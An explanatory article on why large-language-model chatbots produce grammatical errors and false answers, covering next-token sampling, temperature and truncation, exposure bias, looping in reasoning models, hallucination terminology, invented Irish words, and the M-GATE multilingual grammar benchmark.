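# Why chatbots trained on large datasets make grammatical errors and give unreliable answers, and what reduces both

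## How a chatbot writes a reply, and the ways it can go wrong

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. The best-known ones today, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to compose replies. Because the model composes each reply anew, it can make grammatical errors, state something false, or contradict what it wrote earlier. More data and larger models have nearly eliminated grammatical errors in English, but these errors remain common in languages with little text for a model to learn from, and chatbots still give false answers in every language.

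### One token at a time

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Most English words are roughly one token each because English makes up so much of the training text. Words in other languages are split into more tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12 German words of a title by Einstein, including three in "Trägheit" (inertia).

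Suppose a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model takes the question as input and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Charles" gets a high probability because the training text contains many lists of questions with their answers and many pages about Darwin. The program picks "Charles", adds it to the end of the question and runs the model again on the longer text. "Darwin" is now the most probable token, so the program adds it and continues until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. Nothing in this basic procedure looks up the author. If the program had picked "Alfred" at the first step, "Russel" or "Wallace" would probably have followed, and the reply would have been grammatical but false.

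The picking itself is simple arithmetic. Jurafsky and Martin work through it for the phrase "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut down to four words. The network gives each word a raw score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(word) = e^(score of that word) / sum of e^(score) over all words

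The resulting probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A program that always takes the most probable word, a method called greedy decoding, produces the same text every time from the same input, and that text tends to be bland and repetitive. Most chatbots instead draw a word at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up in 44% of attempts and "that" in 8%. This is called sampling, and it is one reason the same question can get two different answers. Sampling can also spoil a sentence now and then, because a real vocabulary contains many odd tokens that are each very improbable but together likely enough to be drawn occasionally. To reduce this risk, developers usually adjust a setting called temperature to favour likely tokens, or exclude the least likely ones.

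### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities come from training, and the first and largest stage of it is pretraining. Developers feed the network a very large body of text and have it predict each token from the ones before. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The size of the error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

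loss = −log p(true next token)

If the phrase above continues with "all", the loss (using natural logarithms) is −log 0.44, or 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53. The loss would be zero if the model had given the right token a probability of 1. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss over many tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

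A model can learn a surprising amount by predicting the next token. It needs some arithmetic to complete "The square root of 4 is ..." and a fact about Virginia Woolf to complete "*A Room of One's Own* was written by ...". But the token that training treats as true is only the one the writer used. If a web page names the wrong inventor of the telephone, the model lowers its loss on that page by making the wrong name more probable. Models learn grammar more reliably than facts because nearly every sentence repeats the rules of grammar, while many facts appear once or never.

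Pretraining also differs from conversation in a way that matters for long replies. During pretraining, the model always predicts the next token from the correct preceding tokens, even when its own predictions were wrong. In a conversation, it predicts the next token from text that includes what it has already written, along with any mistakes.

Pretraining produces a "base model", which is not yet a chatbot. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, gives the example of a quiz question, which a base model may well follow with another one, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Post-training is the later stage that teaches the model to answer. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining on a smaller and better set of texts that pair instructions with good responses. Developers then train the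 model on preferences. In the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank pairs of answers, a second model learns from thousands of those rankings to score answers as people would, and developers adjust the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. More recently, developers have added tasks whose results a program can check, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or running code against its tests.

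Post-training does not fully solve the problem of base models reproducing misinformation, although *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), another guide, says it does. Demonstrations and rankings reward truth only as far as the people who supply them notice it. Automatic checks reward correct results directly, but they exist only for questions whose answers a program can check.

### From stored replies to new ones

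The earliest chatbots followed hand-written rules. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, looked for keywords in the user's message and used them to produce a psychotherapist's stock responses. Later chatbots learned from recorded dialogues instead. Of these, retrieval chatbots select a reply from a pool of existing ones, while generative chatbots write a new one. According to *A Primer on Seq2Seq Models for Generative Chatbots*, by Scotti, Sbattella and Tedesco, retrieval came first because generative models needed more computing power and more text.

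A retrieval chatbot that draws on human conversations can return only sentences that a person once wrote, so its grammar is as good as theirs. It can easily return the wrong sentence for the occasion, but it cannot garble one. Generative chatbots gave up that protection, and in exchange they could respond to messages that nothing in the pool would fit. (The word "retrieval" has since taken on a second meaning, fetching documents for a generative model to base its answer on.)

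*A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) describes one of the first generative systems to attract wide notice, built at Google. The network reads a message token by token and writes the reply in the same way, a design known as sequence-to-sequence. One version, trained on 30 million tokens of IT helpdesk chats, helped a user fix a connection problem. Another was trained on 923 million tokens of film subtitles. On subtitles held back from training, its perplexity was 17, compared with 28 for an older kind of model that counts five-word sequences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, roughly the number of equally likely options a model faces at each token. Most of the questions Vinyals and Le asked the subtitle model did not occur in its training data, so it was doing more than repeating stored lines.

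"A Neural Conversational Model" reported that its model conversed well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". People talk to exchange information, usually over more than one turn, but the model had learned only to predict the next step. The paper also noted that nothing in the design ensured consistency or general knowledge of the world. Post-training can be seen as a later response to the first problem, since it replaces the objective. The lack of consistency and world knowledge has been harder to fix.

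Systems of this generation also tended to answer almost any message with "I don't know". Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a similar network on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines and listed its most probable replies. For "what is your name?" the top reply was "I don't know", with an average log probability of −0.91, where values nearer zero are more probable. "My name is Robert" scored −1.55. "I don't know" scored higher because it appeared in about 0.45% of the training sentences, a large share for one phrase, and fits nearly any message, whereas the probability of a real answer is divided among Robert, John and every other name. The reply was therefore not evidence that the model had detected a gap in its knowledge, which makes it different from abstention, in which a chatbot declines to answer a question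 it would probably get wrong.

Li and colleagues tried to correct this by changing how the program chose among replies. From the log probability of a reply given the message, they subtracted a fraction of its log probability regardless of the message:

score = log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

Replies that are probable whatever the message lose points, and λ sets how many. On the subtitle data, the number of different words rose from 0.56% to 1.84% of all the words the system produced. But fluent sentences are also probable whatever the message, and a model like this relies largely on that probability to keep its replies grammatical. The penalty therefore lowered the scores of fluent sentences too, and the system began to select ungrammatical ones. Li and colleagues had to limit the penalty to the first few words of each reply.

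By the late 2010s, some researchers doubted that training on fixed collections of text could ever produce a general-purpose conversational agent. In a set of slides, *The Problem(s) with Neural Chatbots*, Lowe argued that it probably could not, because such text teaches mainly the statistical structure of language and little of its function. Increases in scale have since made much of that pessimism outdated. The training text of Llama 3.1 405B is about 16,000 times the size of the subtitle collection that Vinyals and Le used, and models of its kind hold long and useful conversations. However, these models also have post-training, which adds feedback that a fixed collection of text lacks.

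### Kinds of failure

The old systems still provide useful examples because their mistakes are so easy to see. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) sort mistakes by the aim a reply fails to meet, classing replies as linguistically faulty, factually wrong or harmful. Harmful replies raise separate questions. The table below divides linguistic and factual mistakes further. Its examples of wrong language and invented words are constructed.

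| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Ungrammatical sentence | Asked "what is moral?", the model of Vinyals and Le returned "what empowered humanity, what intellectual the essence is". |
| Repetitive or incoherent text | A system in the slides by Lowe began "i'm not a big fan of cats" and went on with the word "dogs" more than twenty times. |
| Wrong language | A user writes in Danish and the reply slips into Norwegian halfway through. |
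| Invented word | A reply recommends "refrigeratement" of the leftovers. |
| False statement | Asked how many legs a spider has, the model of Vinyals and Le returned "three, i think". |
| Inconsistent answer | The same model gave its job as lawyer when asked "what is your job?" and as doctor when asked "what do you do?". |

A model can invent words because its tokens can be pieces of words. It can join "refrigerate" and "ment" as easily as it joins the parts of a real noun. A reader who knows the language can spot an invented word, a broken sentence or a switch of language from the reply alone. Noticing the spider's missing legs requires outside knowledge, and only someone who asks twice can see the change of profession.

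Fluency, the quality of reading like natural text, is poor evidence that a reply is true. Asked who Bill Clinton is, the subtitle model answered "he's a billionaire", which sounds natural but is false. Asked the usual colour of a leaf, it answered "it is a green one", which is correct but not something a native speaker would say. That second answer is still grammatical, because grammaticality concerns only whether a sentence obeys the rules of its language. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) excludes fluency as a criterion because nearly every output of current models is fluent, so it barely distinguishes one from another.

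False and inconsistent answers overlap more than the table suggests. Kim and colleagues asked models of the Gemma and Llama families each question in 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and five sampling settings, none of which added a hint. Some errors disappeared under at least one variant, and they call these semantic illusions, after the people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although it was Noah. Other errors persisted under every variant, and the model never expressed doubt. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. At rates that low, some correct answers may be lucky guesses, and testing more variants can only increase the number of errors classed as semantic illusions. Even so, one wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact. Because a model can answer a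 question correctly once and then get it wrong, consistency means being right every time a question is repeated or reworded.

Writers disagree about what to call a chatbot's confident falsehoods. "Hallucination" is the established word, but Pantsar and Fabry object that it means a perceptual experience without a stimulus, while chatbots have no perceptual experiences and produce language, which is closer to acting than to perceiving. Others prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with no intent to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry reply that a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* favours "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without concern for truth, because a chatbot cannot care. Pantsar and Fabry reject that word too, and ask what anyone would lose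 by dropping mental metaphors altogether. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and reserve "confabulation" for errors that no rewording removes. The metaphor probably matters less than the definition. The plainest definition of a hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, which excludes "I don't know". Yet only 35% of the papers that Kim and colleagues audited, all with "hallucination" in the title, define it as a confident or plausible error. Two studies of the same chatbot can therefore report different hallucination rates because one of them counts "I don't know" as a hallucination.

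## Experiments on how each word is chosen

The program that picks words using a language model's probabilities can fail even when the probabilities are sound. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began sending gibberish. Some replies mixed Spanish and English, and others contained made-up words or kept repeating a phrase, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (2024). One reply quoted in Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) included the line "Please, share with there-forth combo desire!" OpenAI traced the fault to the step that chooses the tokens. Each token has a number, and on certain graphics processors the calculation produced slightly wrong numbers, so the replies made no sense. A software fix had restored normal replies by the next morning. A related bug, in the code that finds the most probable tokens, affected Anthropic's Claude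 Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks in 2025, according to InfoQ (2025).

Ordinary sampling can do similar damage on a small scale without any bug, whenever it draws one of the very improbable tokens.

### Temperature

Temperature controls how often that happens. The program divides every score by the temperature, T, before it applies softmax:

p(word) = e^(score of that word / T) / sum of e^(score / T) over all words

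In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", a temperature (T) of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged at 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". At T = 0.5 the scores double, and the probabilities become 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02. At T = 2 the scores halve, and the probabilities are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. "All" is 30 times as probable as "that" at the low temperature but only 2.3 times as probable at the high one. The words keep the same ranking at every temperature. As T approaches zero, the top word's probability approaches 1, which is why "temperature 0" usually means greedy decoding.

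Any of these four words could continue the phrase, so a high temperature does no harm here. A real vocabulary is much larger. Suppose that 50,000 tokens would each ruin the sentence, and that the model gives each of them a probability of one in 50 million. The model would still pick one of them about once in every 1,000 draws, and more often at higher temperatures. In a pricing experiment in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), the model's replies became erratic and nonsensical once the temperature passed 1.8.

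### How small risks add up

A 200-token reply is about 150 English words long. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a bad one, the chance that the reply contains at least one is

1 − 0.999^200 = 0.18, or about 18%.

If each token has a 1% chance of being an error, the chance that a 200-token reply contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. By this arithmetic, long replies from even a very good model should nearly always contain an error.

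The calculation assumes that every token carries the same risk of error and that one error doesn't affect the risk of another. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue instead that reliability depends on a few decisive tokens. If a reply has ten decisive tokens with a 2% risk each and the rest are safe, the chance of an error is again about 18%. Doubling the reply's length with routine words would leave that chance at 18%, whereas the simple formula predicts 33%.

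*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) re-examines five papers that people often cite as proof that reliability falls steeply with length. In one, accuracy was 59% on three-digit multiplication and 4% on four-digit. Multiplying four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products instead of 9, so a constant error rate per product would have reduced accuracy only to about 39%. In another, most models performed well at finding a single fact in texts of up to 4,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the number of pieces a model had to combine increased, and the token count did not predict that number well.

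Errors can also cause further errors, because a bad token stays in the text from which the model predicts the next one. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model of this:

risk at step t ≈ q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

Here q is the risk of an error at a token when all earlier tokens are correct, and c is how strongly earlier errors raise that risk. With illustrative values of 0.1% for q and 0.01 for c, the risk at the 200th token is about 0.7%. The chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is still 18%, but more errors tend to follow the first.

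### Exposure bias

Researchers call the underlying mismatch exposure bias. A model is trained to predict each word from human text, but when it writes an answer, it predicts each word from text that includes its own earlier output. Exposure bias is fairly well established, though researchers disagree about how large it is.

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a model's own text leads it astray by having models continue either a passage by a human writer or one the model had generated. If the effect were large, the human passages should have led to much better continuations. The continuations were only somewhat better, and the damage from the model's own text did not seem to grow as the text went on. The paper concluded that the field might be overestimating the problem.

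*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) is less reassuring, as it used a different measure and found that errors accumulate over a text. The model's total error was higher than it would be if each token added only the average error per step, and any such excess must come from accumulation. Perplexity misses this excess because it is usually calculated by giving the model the correct preceding tokens. Lower exposure bias was correlated with more coherent and less repetitive text, but this does not prove that one caused the other.

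Both studies predate current chatbots, but the theory in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is doubtful for models that write out their working, because their training text includes many examples of going back to correct a step.

### Repetition, incoherence and the remedies

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known experiment comparing methods of choosing tokens, reported in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, the openings of web pages and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of each text, which is low when the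 text is very predictable to the model.

| Method | Repetitive texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Top-k sampling (k = 40) | 0.78% | 6.9 |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.95) | 0.36% | 13.1 |

Beam search keeps several partial texts at once and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Given a story about unicorns in the Andes, it kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Each repetition of a phrase made another more likely, so the model kept repeating it. Unrestricted sampling avoided these loops but produced nonsense, such as a creature called the "umidauda" in a story about stranded whales.

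The same model with the same parameters produced both kinds of bad text, so the difference came from how tokens were chosen. The result also shows that the most probable text is not the most natural, since human writing was far less predictable than beam search output. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

To fix this, they removed the improbable tokens before sampling. Several such truncation rules now exist. The table applies four of them to the phrase above at a temperature of 1, with settings that show how they differ.

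| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Result for "So long and thanks for" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 2) | The k most probable | all, the |
| Top-p, or nucleus (p = 0.9) | The smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p | all, the, your |
| Min-p (0.2) | Those at least 0.2 times as probable as the top token | all, the, your |
| Top-nσ (n = 1) | Those with scores within n standard deviations of the highest | all, the |

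The program then scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. The weakness of top-k is that k is fixed. Only one or two tokens make sense after "The capital of France is", while hundreds do after "She bought a". Nucleus sampling keeps fewer tokens in the first case and more in the second. It reached 0.97 on a score that combined human judgements with statistical measures. Top-k reached 0.94 when k was 640 but only 0.19 when k was 40, so much of the advantage of nucleus sampling over top-k came from not having to find the right k.

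In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical reason why truncation works. They proved that discarding every token below a certain probability can guarantee that each remaining token has some chance of coming next in real text.

Another approach was to change the training. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for giving probability to words that have already appeared:

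penalty = −sum of log(1 − p(word)) over earlier words, except the true next word

The penalty for repeating an earlier word grows with the probability the model gives that word: a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while 0.01 adds only 0.01. In the experiments in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), this penalty reduced the share of repeated four-token sequences under greedy decoding by 36%, to 28.3%. A further version, which has the model write a continuation during training and penalises the repeated sequences in it, brought the share down to 5.8%. Two groups of judges preferred this version's text to text produced by nucleus sampling from an ordinary model, in 59% and 83% of comparisons. However, according to *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022), the word-by-word penalty can make irrelevant words more likely,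 because the probability it takes from repeated words is shifted to other words.

Some current models still need a simpler fix, a repetition penalty that lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. The experiments in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) use this penalty, a documented way to prevent degenerate output, with Google's Gemma models.

### Do the settings still matter?

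Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models trained on the same objective would stop repeating themselves. In ordinary chatbots, however, looping became less severe as models grew and developers improved the examples used in post-training. It returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on problems from an American school mathematics contest, and every model looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the 32-billion-parameter model whose outputs it was trained on. The smaller model looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones.

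The proposed explanation is imperfect learning. Suppose that the training text takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the small model cannot tell the correct step from four others, it splits the 70% equally among the five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact still has 30%, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. A higher temperature lets the model stop restating the fact, but its working remains longer than necessary because it still cannot tell which step is correct.

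Pipis and colleagues also had the larger model continue the small model's text from just before the small model began to loop, again with greedy decoding. The larger model made progress and did not get stuck. This is a single example, but it suggests that a poor opening does less harm to a model that has learned the task better, which is relevant to the dispute about exposure bias.

Greedy decoding can therefore reduce accuracy as well as harm style. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), a small reasoning model solved 61.7% of a set of mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6, because greedy responses often looped or ran out of space. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for such models, partly to avoid loops.

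Too high a temperature causes a different kind of failure. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models with up to 12 billion parameters on school mathematics and on multiple-choice questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the multiple-choice test, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because more of their responses ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. Post-training affected the size of the loss, since two models built on the same base lost 38 and 19 points.

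At a temperature of 1.3, truncation recovered most of the lost accuracy. At 0.7 and 1.0, it brought no clear gain to models whose accuracy had held up. La Rosa used only 50 questions per test, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The models reasoned in writing before they answered, but La Rosa switched off the separate "thinking" mode that some offer, so the results may not apply to that mode. Still, the usual default temperatures lie between 0.6 and 1.0, and 12 of the 13 models maintained their accuracy in that range. The older finding that truncation is essential seems to apply mainly to weaker models and higher temperatures.

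The loops return when the input is long. Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 open models on questions about sets of documents at four temperatures. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B ran on without end in 14% of responses at temperature 0 and in 2% at temperature 1. For one model with 200,000 tokens, the rate at temperature 0 was 48 times the rate at temperature 1.

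Developers have begun to limit users' control over these settings. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic let programmers set temperature or top-p, but not both. According to OpenRouter (2026), a service that connects programmers to many models, temperature, top-p and top-k have no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

### Sampling and missing facts

Many users set the temperature to 0, hoping for more truthful answers. Roig found that this gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, but the differences were usually about two points, compared with more than 70 between the best and worst models. Roig also reports that a temperature above 0 gave the fewest made-up answers in 53% of combinations. This is weak evidence for raising the temperature, because three of the four settings were above 0, and one of them would come out best about 75%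 of the time if temperature had no effect.

Other experiments appear to show that temperature has a large effect on factual accuracy. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), every model became less accurate as the temperature rose, and some small models lost over 60% of their accuracy. But the experiment used only questions that each model had already answered correctly, so random variation could only lower accuracy.

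Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, avoided this problem by keeping all the questions. They asked four open models 1,094 questions about thinly documented facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 altered the share of replies that gave every documented answer by less than half a percentage point. One model, Gemma 4 31B, gave no acceptable answer to about 30% of the questions at either temperature.

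A low temperature does not guarantee consistent answers. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), GPT 5.4 checked engineering requirements for flaws at temperature 0 and missed between 50% and 80% of the flaws, depending on the run. Small rounding differences on the servers may partly explain this variation, because they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

Suppose a user asks for the birth year of an obscure chemist, and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to 1912, which is wrong, and 0.3 to 1921, which is right. Greedy decoding returns 1912 every time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 returns 1921 in 30% of attempts, but nothing in those replies shows that they are correct. Because temperature never changes the order of the options, no setting makes 1921 the most probable. For this reason, *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of industrial uses, does not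 treat temperature as a remedy for hallucination. If the training text never mentioned the chemist's birth, the model can only draw from a range of plausible years. Comparing several draws can reveal that uncertainty, but it cannot supply the correct year. Truncation cannot supply it either, because it removes tokens that would not fit the sentence, and every year from 1900 to 1930 fits.

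## Tests of grammar in English and other languages

A model can make a grammatical error in any language by happening to sample an unlikely word. It can also make one because it assigns a wrong form a higher probability than the right one. This second kind of error is now rare in English but more common in languages with little training text, and it can happen even in a well-documented language when the subject is specialised.

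### From English to Irish

Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, surveyed 44 studies that compare AI-written text with human writing. They report that AI-written English contains fewer grammatical errors than English written by people, but this finding comes from only one study, by André and colleagues in 2023. Because 57% of the studies used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, the survey also gives little idea of how large the difference is today. AI-written English probably still has fewer errors, since later models are stronger than GPT-3.5. The other differences that researchers found in AI-written English were mostly stylistic, such as more nouns, a narrower vocabulary and more repetition.

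Forty of the studies looked at English. Japanese and Chinese came next, with two studies each. One of the studies of Japanese, by Yanagita and colleagues in 2024, examined AI-written descriptions of medical cases. Grammatical mistakes were common, and some expressions were in the wrong script or the wrong language. The descriptions also included diseases and drugs that do not exist.

A general shortage of Japanese text cannot explain this, since about 5.7% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, are in Japanese, more than are in Spanish or French. But clinical Japanese text is much rarer, and the basic procedure for generating a reply doesn't restrict it to one language. At each step, the model gives some probability to tokens from every language it was trained on. If the right Japanese term is rare in the training text, a foreign term can get a higher probability.

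Similar failures occur in translation. Guerreiro and colleagues found in 2023 that language models make different mistakes from older translation programs, including translating into the wrong language and not translating at all. Models can also make up words in the right language. Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency*, looked for such words in translations from English into Irish by two ChatGPT models of the GPT-4 family. A first trial with general news produced none, so they switched to three technical texts about wind turbines, computer chips and synthetic life, totaling about 24,000 tokens. Counting only nouns and verbs, the larger model made up 21 words (0.86 per 1,000 tokens) and the smaller one, called Mini, made up 52 (2.14 per 1,000 tokens).

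Of the invented words, 71% of the larger model's and 40% of the smaller one's follow the rules of Irish word formation. For "benchmarks", the larger model wrote "bhinncheisteanna", which joins "binn" (peak) to "ceisteanna" (questions) and softens the first consonant of the second word, as Irish compounds require. The word is well formed but means nothing like "benchmarks". Compounds that follow this rule are common in Irish text, but the Irish word for a benchmark is rare. The model had learned the rule but not the word, so this kind of error is more like a false statement than a grammatical error.

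Other invented words are based on English. "Tendeann" is the English verb "tend" with an Irish ending, and "fanaithe" is the English noun "fan" with an Irish plural ending. For "windmill", Mini wrote "gaothmhoill", from "gaoth" (wind) and "moill", which looks like "mill" but means "delay". For "you know", it wrote "aknowimid", apparently from "acknowledge". Irish speakers also borrow from English. A 1959 dictionary translated "zoo" as "gairdín ainmhithe" (garden of animals), but one from 1977 has "zú". Some of the invented words may be useful. Irish had no official word for "microcontroller", and Castilho and colleagues consider "micririaltóir" a good attempt at one.

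Their instructions probably increased the number of invented words. They told the models to translate everything except names, and told any model that left a word in English to translate that word too. A model that did not know the Irish term therefore could not keep the English one.

### M-GATE: can models spot an error?

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a much broader test, covering 30 languages from English to Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. The test showed 53 models one sentence at a time and asked whether it had any grammar or spelling issues, yes or no. All three researchers work for RWS, a language-services company that employs professional linguists and so has a commercial interest in showing that models still need human checking. RWS keeps the test sentences private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also prevents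 anyone outside the company from repeating the test exactly.

Three linguists per language wrote sentences intended to fool language models. As they worked, a program showed them how five mid-range models judged each sentence, and a sentence qualified only if it fooled at least two of them. RWS paid only for sentences that qualified, which gave the linguists a reason to submit doubtful ones, so the other two linguists for that language checked each sentence. About 17% failed. Burkert and colleagues then took the 50 hardest sentences with an error and the 50 hardest without one in each language.

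The errors mostly involve rules that English lacks. One Finnish example uses "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the standard "Thaimaahan". A Czech example uses the wrong case after a verb meaning "to avoid", because a verb with nearly the same meaning takes that case. For English, the linguists chose difficult points such as the subjunctive in "it is important that he go".

The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which runs from −1 to 1. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge who guesses or always gives the same answer scores 0. The highest-scoring model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 78% of the errors and correctly accepted 58% of the sound sentences. For 100 sentences, that gives:

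| | Model reports an error | Model reports no error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sentences with an error | 39 | 11 |
| 50 correct sentences | 21 | 29 |

The formula multiplies the two kinds of right answer, subtracts the product of the two kinds of wrong answer, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

MCC = (39 × 29 − 21 × 11) / √(50 × 50 × 60 × 40) = 900 / 2,449 = 0.37

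The reported score of 0.36 is an average over the 30 languages. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also scored 0.36, and no other model exceeded 0.30 by a clear margin. The median score was −0.02, and 29 of the 53 models scored zero or less.

Those scores are not error rates for ordinary writing, because Burkert and colleagues kept only sentences that at least two models had already misjudged. Any model with the same weaknesses would do badly on them. This selection also explains how a model can score below zero, which would otherwise mean that it did worse than a coin toss. The median score was 0.19 on sentences that two of the five models had misjudged, and −0.35 on sentences that four or five had misjudged.

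To see how models handle easier errors, Burkert and colleagues retested five of them on 541 sentences left out of the benchmark.

| Model | MCC on the easier sentences | MCC on the selected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

If a model misses errors as often as it raises false alarms, a score of 0.94 means that it classifies 97% of the sentences correctly, and 0.68 means 84%. Burkert and colleagues describe the errors in the easier set as typical, but that set is also biased because they included only sentences that at most one of the five models had misclassified. Performance on the errors in everyday text could lie between the scores in the two columns.

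Judging a sentence also differs from writing one, so a model could reliably write a form correctly and still fail to judge it. To write "to Thailand" correctly in Finnish, a model only has to give "Thaimaahan" a higher probability than "Thaimaaseen". To judge the sentence, it has to detect the wrong form in someone else's text and report it in answer to an English question.

Models missed errors somewhat more often than they raised false alarms, and the average model caught only 44% of the errors. Burkert and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the linguists included many mistakes that native speakers make. Such mistakes are common in the training text, so a model learns to treat them as normal. If so, training on more text of the same kind would not help much, because it would contain the same mistakes.

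The answers were also inconsistent. When Burkert and colleagues ran the test three times at each model's default temperature, accuracy in a given language typically differed by 22 percentage points between the best and worst runs. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 10 points.

Letting a model reason in writing before it answered helped in most cases. GPT-5.4's score rose from −0.16 without reasoning to 0.03 with medium effort and 0.07 with high effort. But scores fell by 0.28 for Mistral Small 4, 0.25 for Mistral Medium 3.5 and 0.23 for Grok 4.20. Grok's accuracy fell from 60% to 49%, and Burkert and colleagues confirmed that its answers were wrong and that their program had not misread them. Reasoning improved the same three models' translations, so it did not weaken their command of languages in general. Burkert and colleagues suspect that developers train reasoning more to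 produce good text than to make strict yes-or-no decisions.

### How much a language's share of the training text matters

The grammar scores cannot show which languages models handle best, because each language was tested with different sentences. Nearly every model did no better than chance in Japanese, while most did better than chance in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, even though Common Crawl has about 2,000 times as many pages in Japanese. The Japanese sentences were probably harder.

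M-GATE therefore includes a translation test that uses the same 100 English sentences for all 29 other languages. A model translates each sentence into the other language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three smaller models from different companies rate how much of the meaning was preserved. Their average ratings correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional linguists. On the 50 hardest sentences, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1, models averaged 0.88 for German and 0.89 for Brazilian Portuguese, but only 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian.

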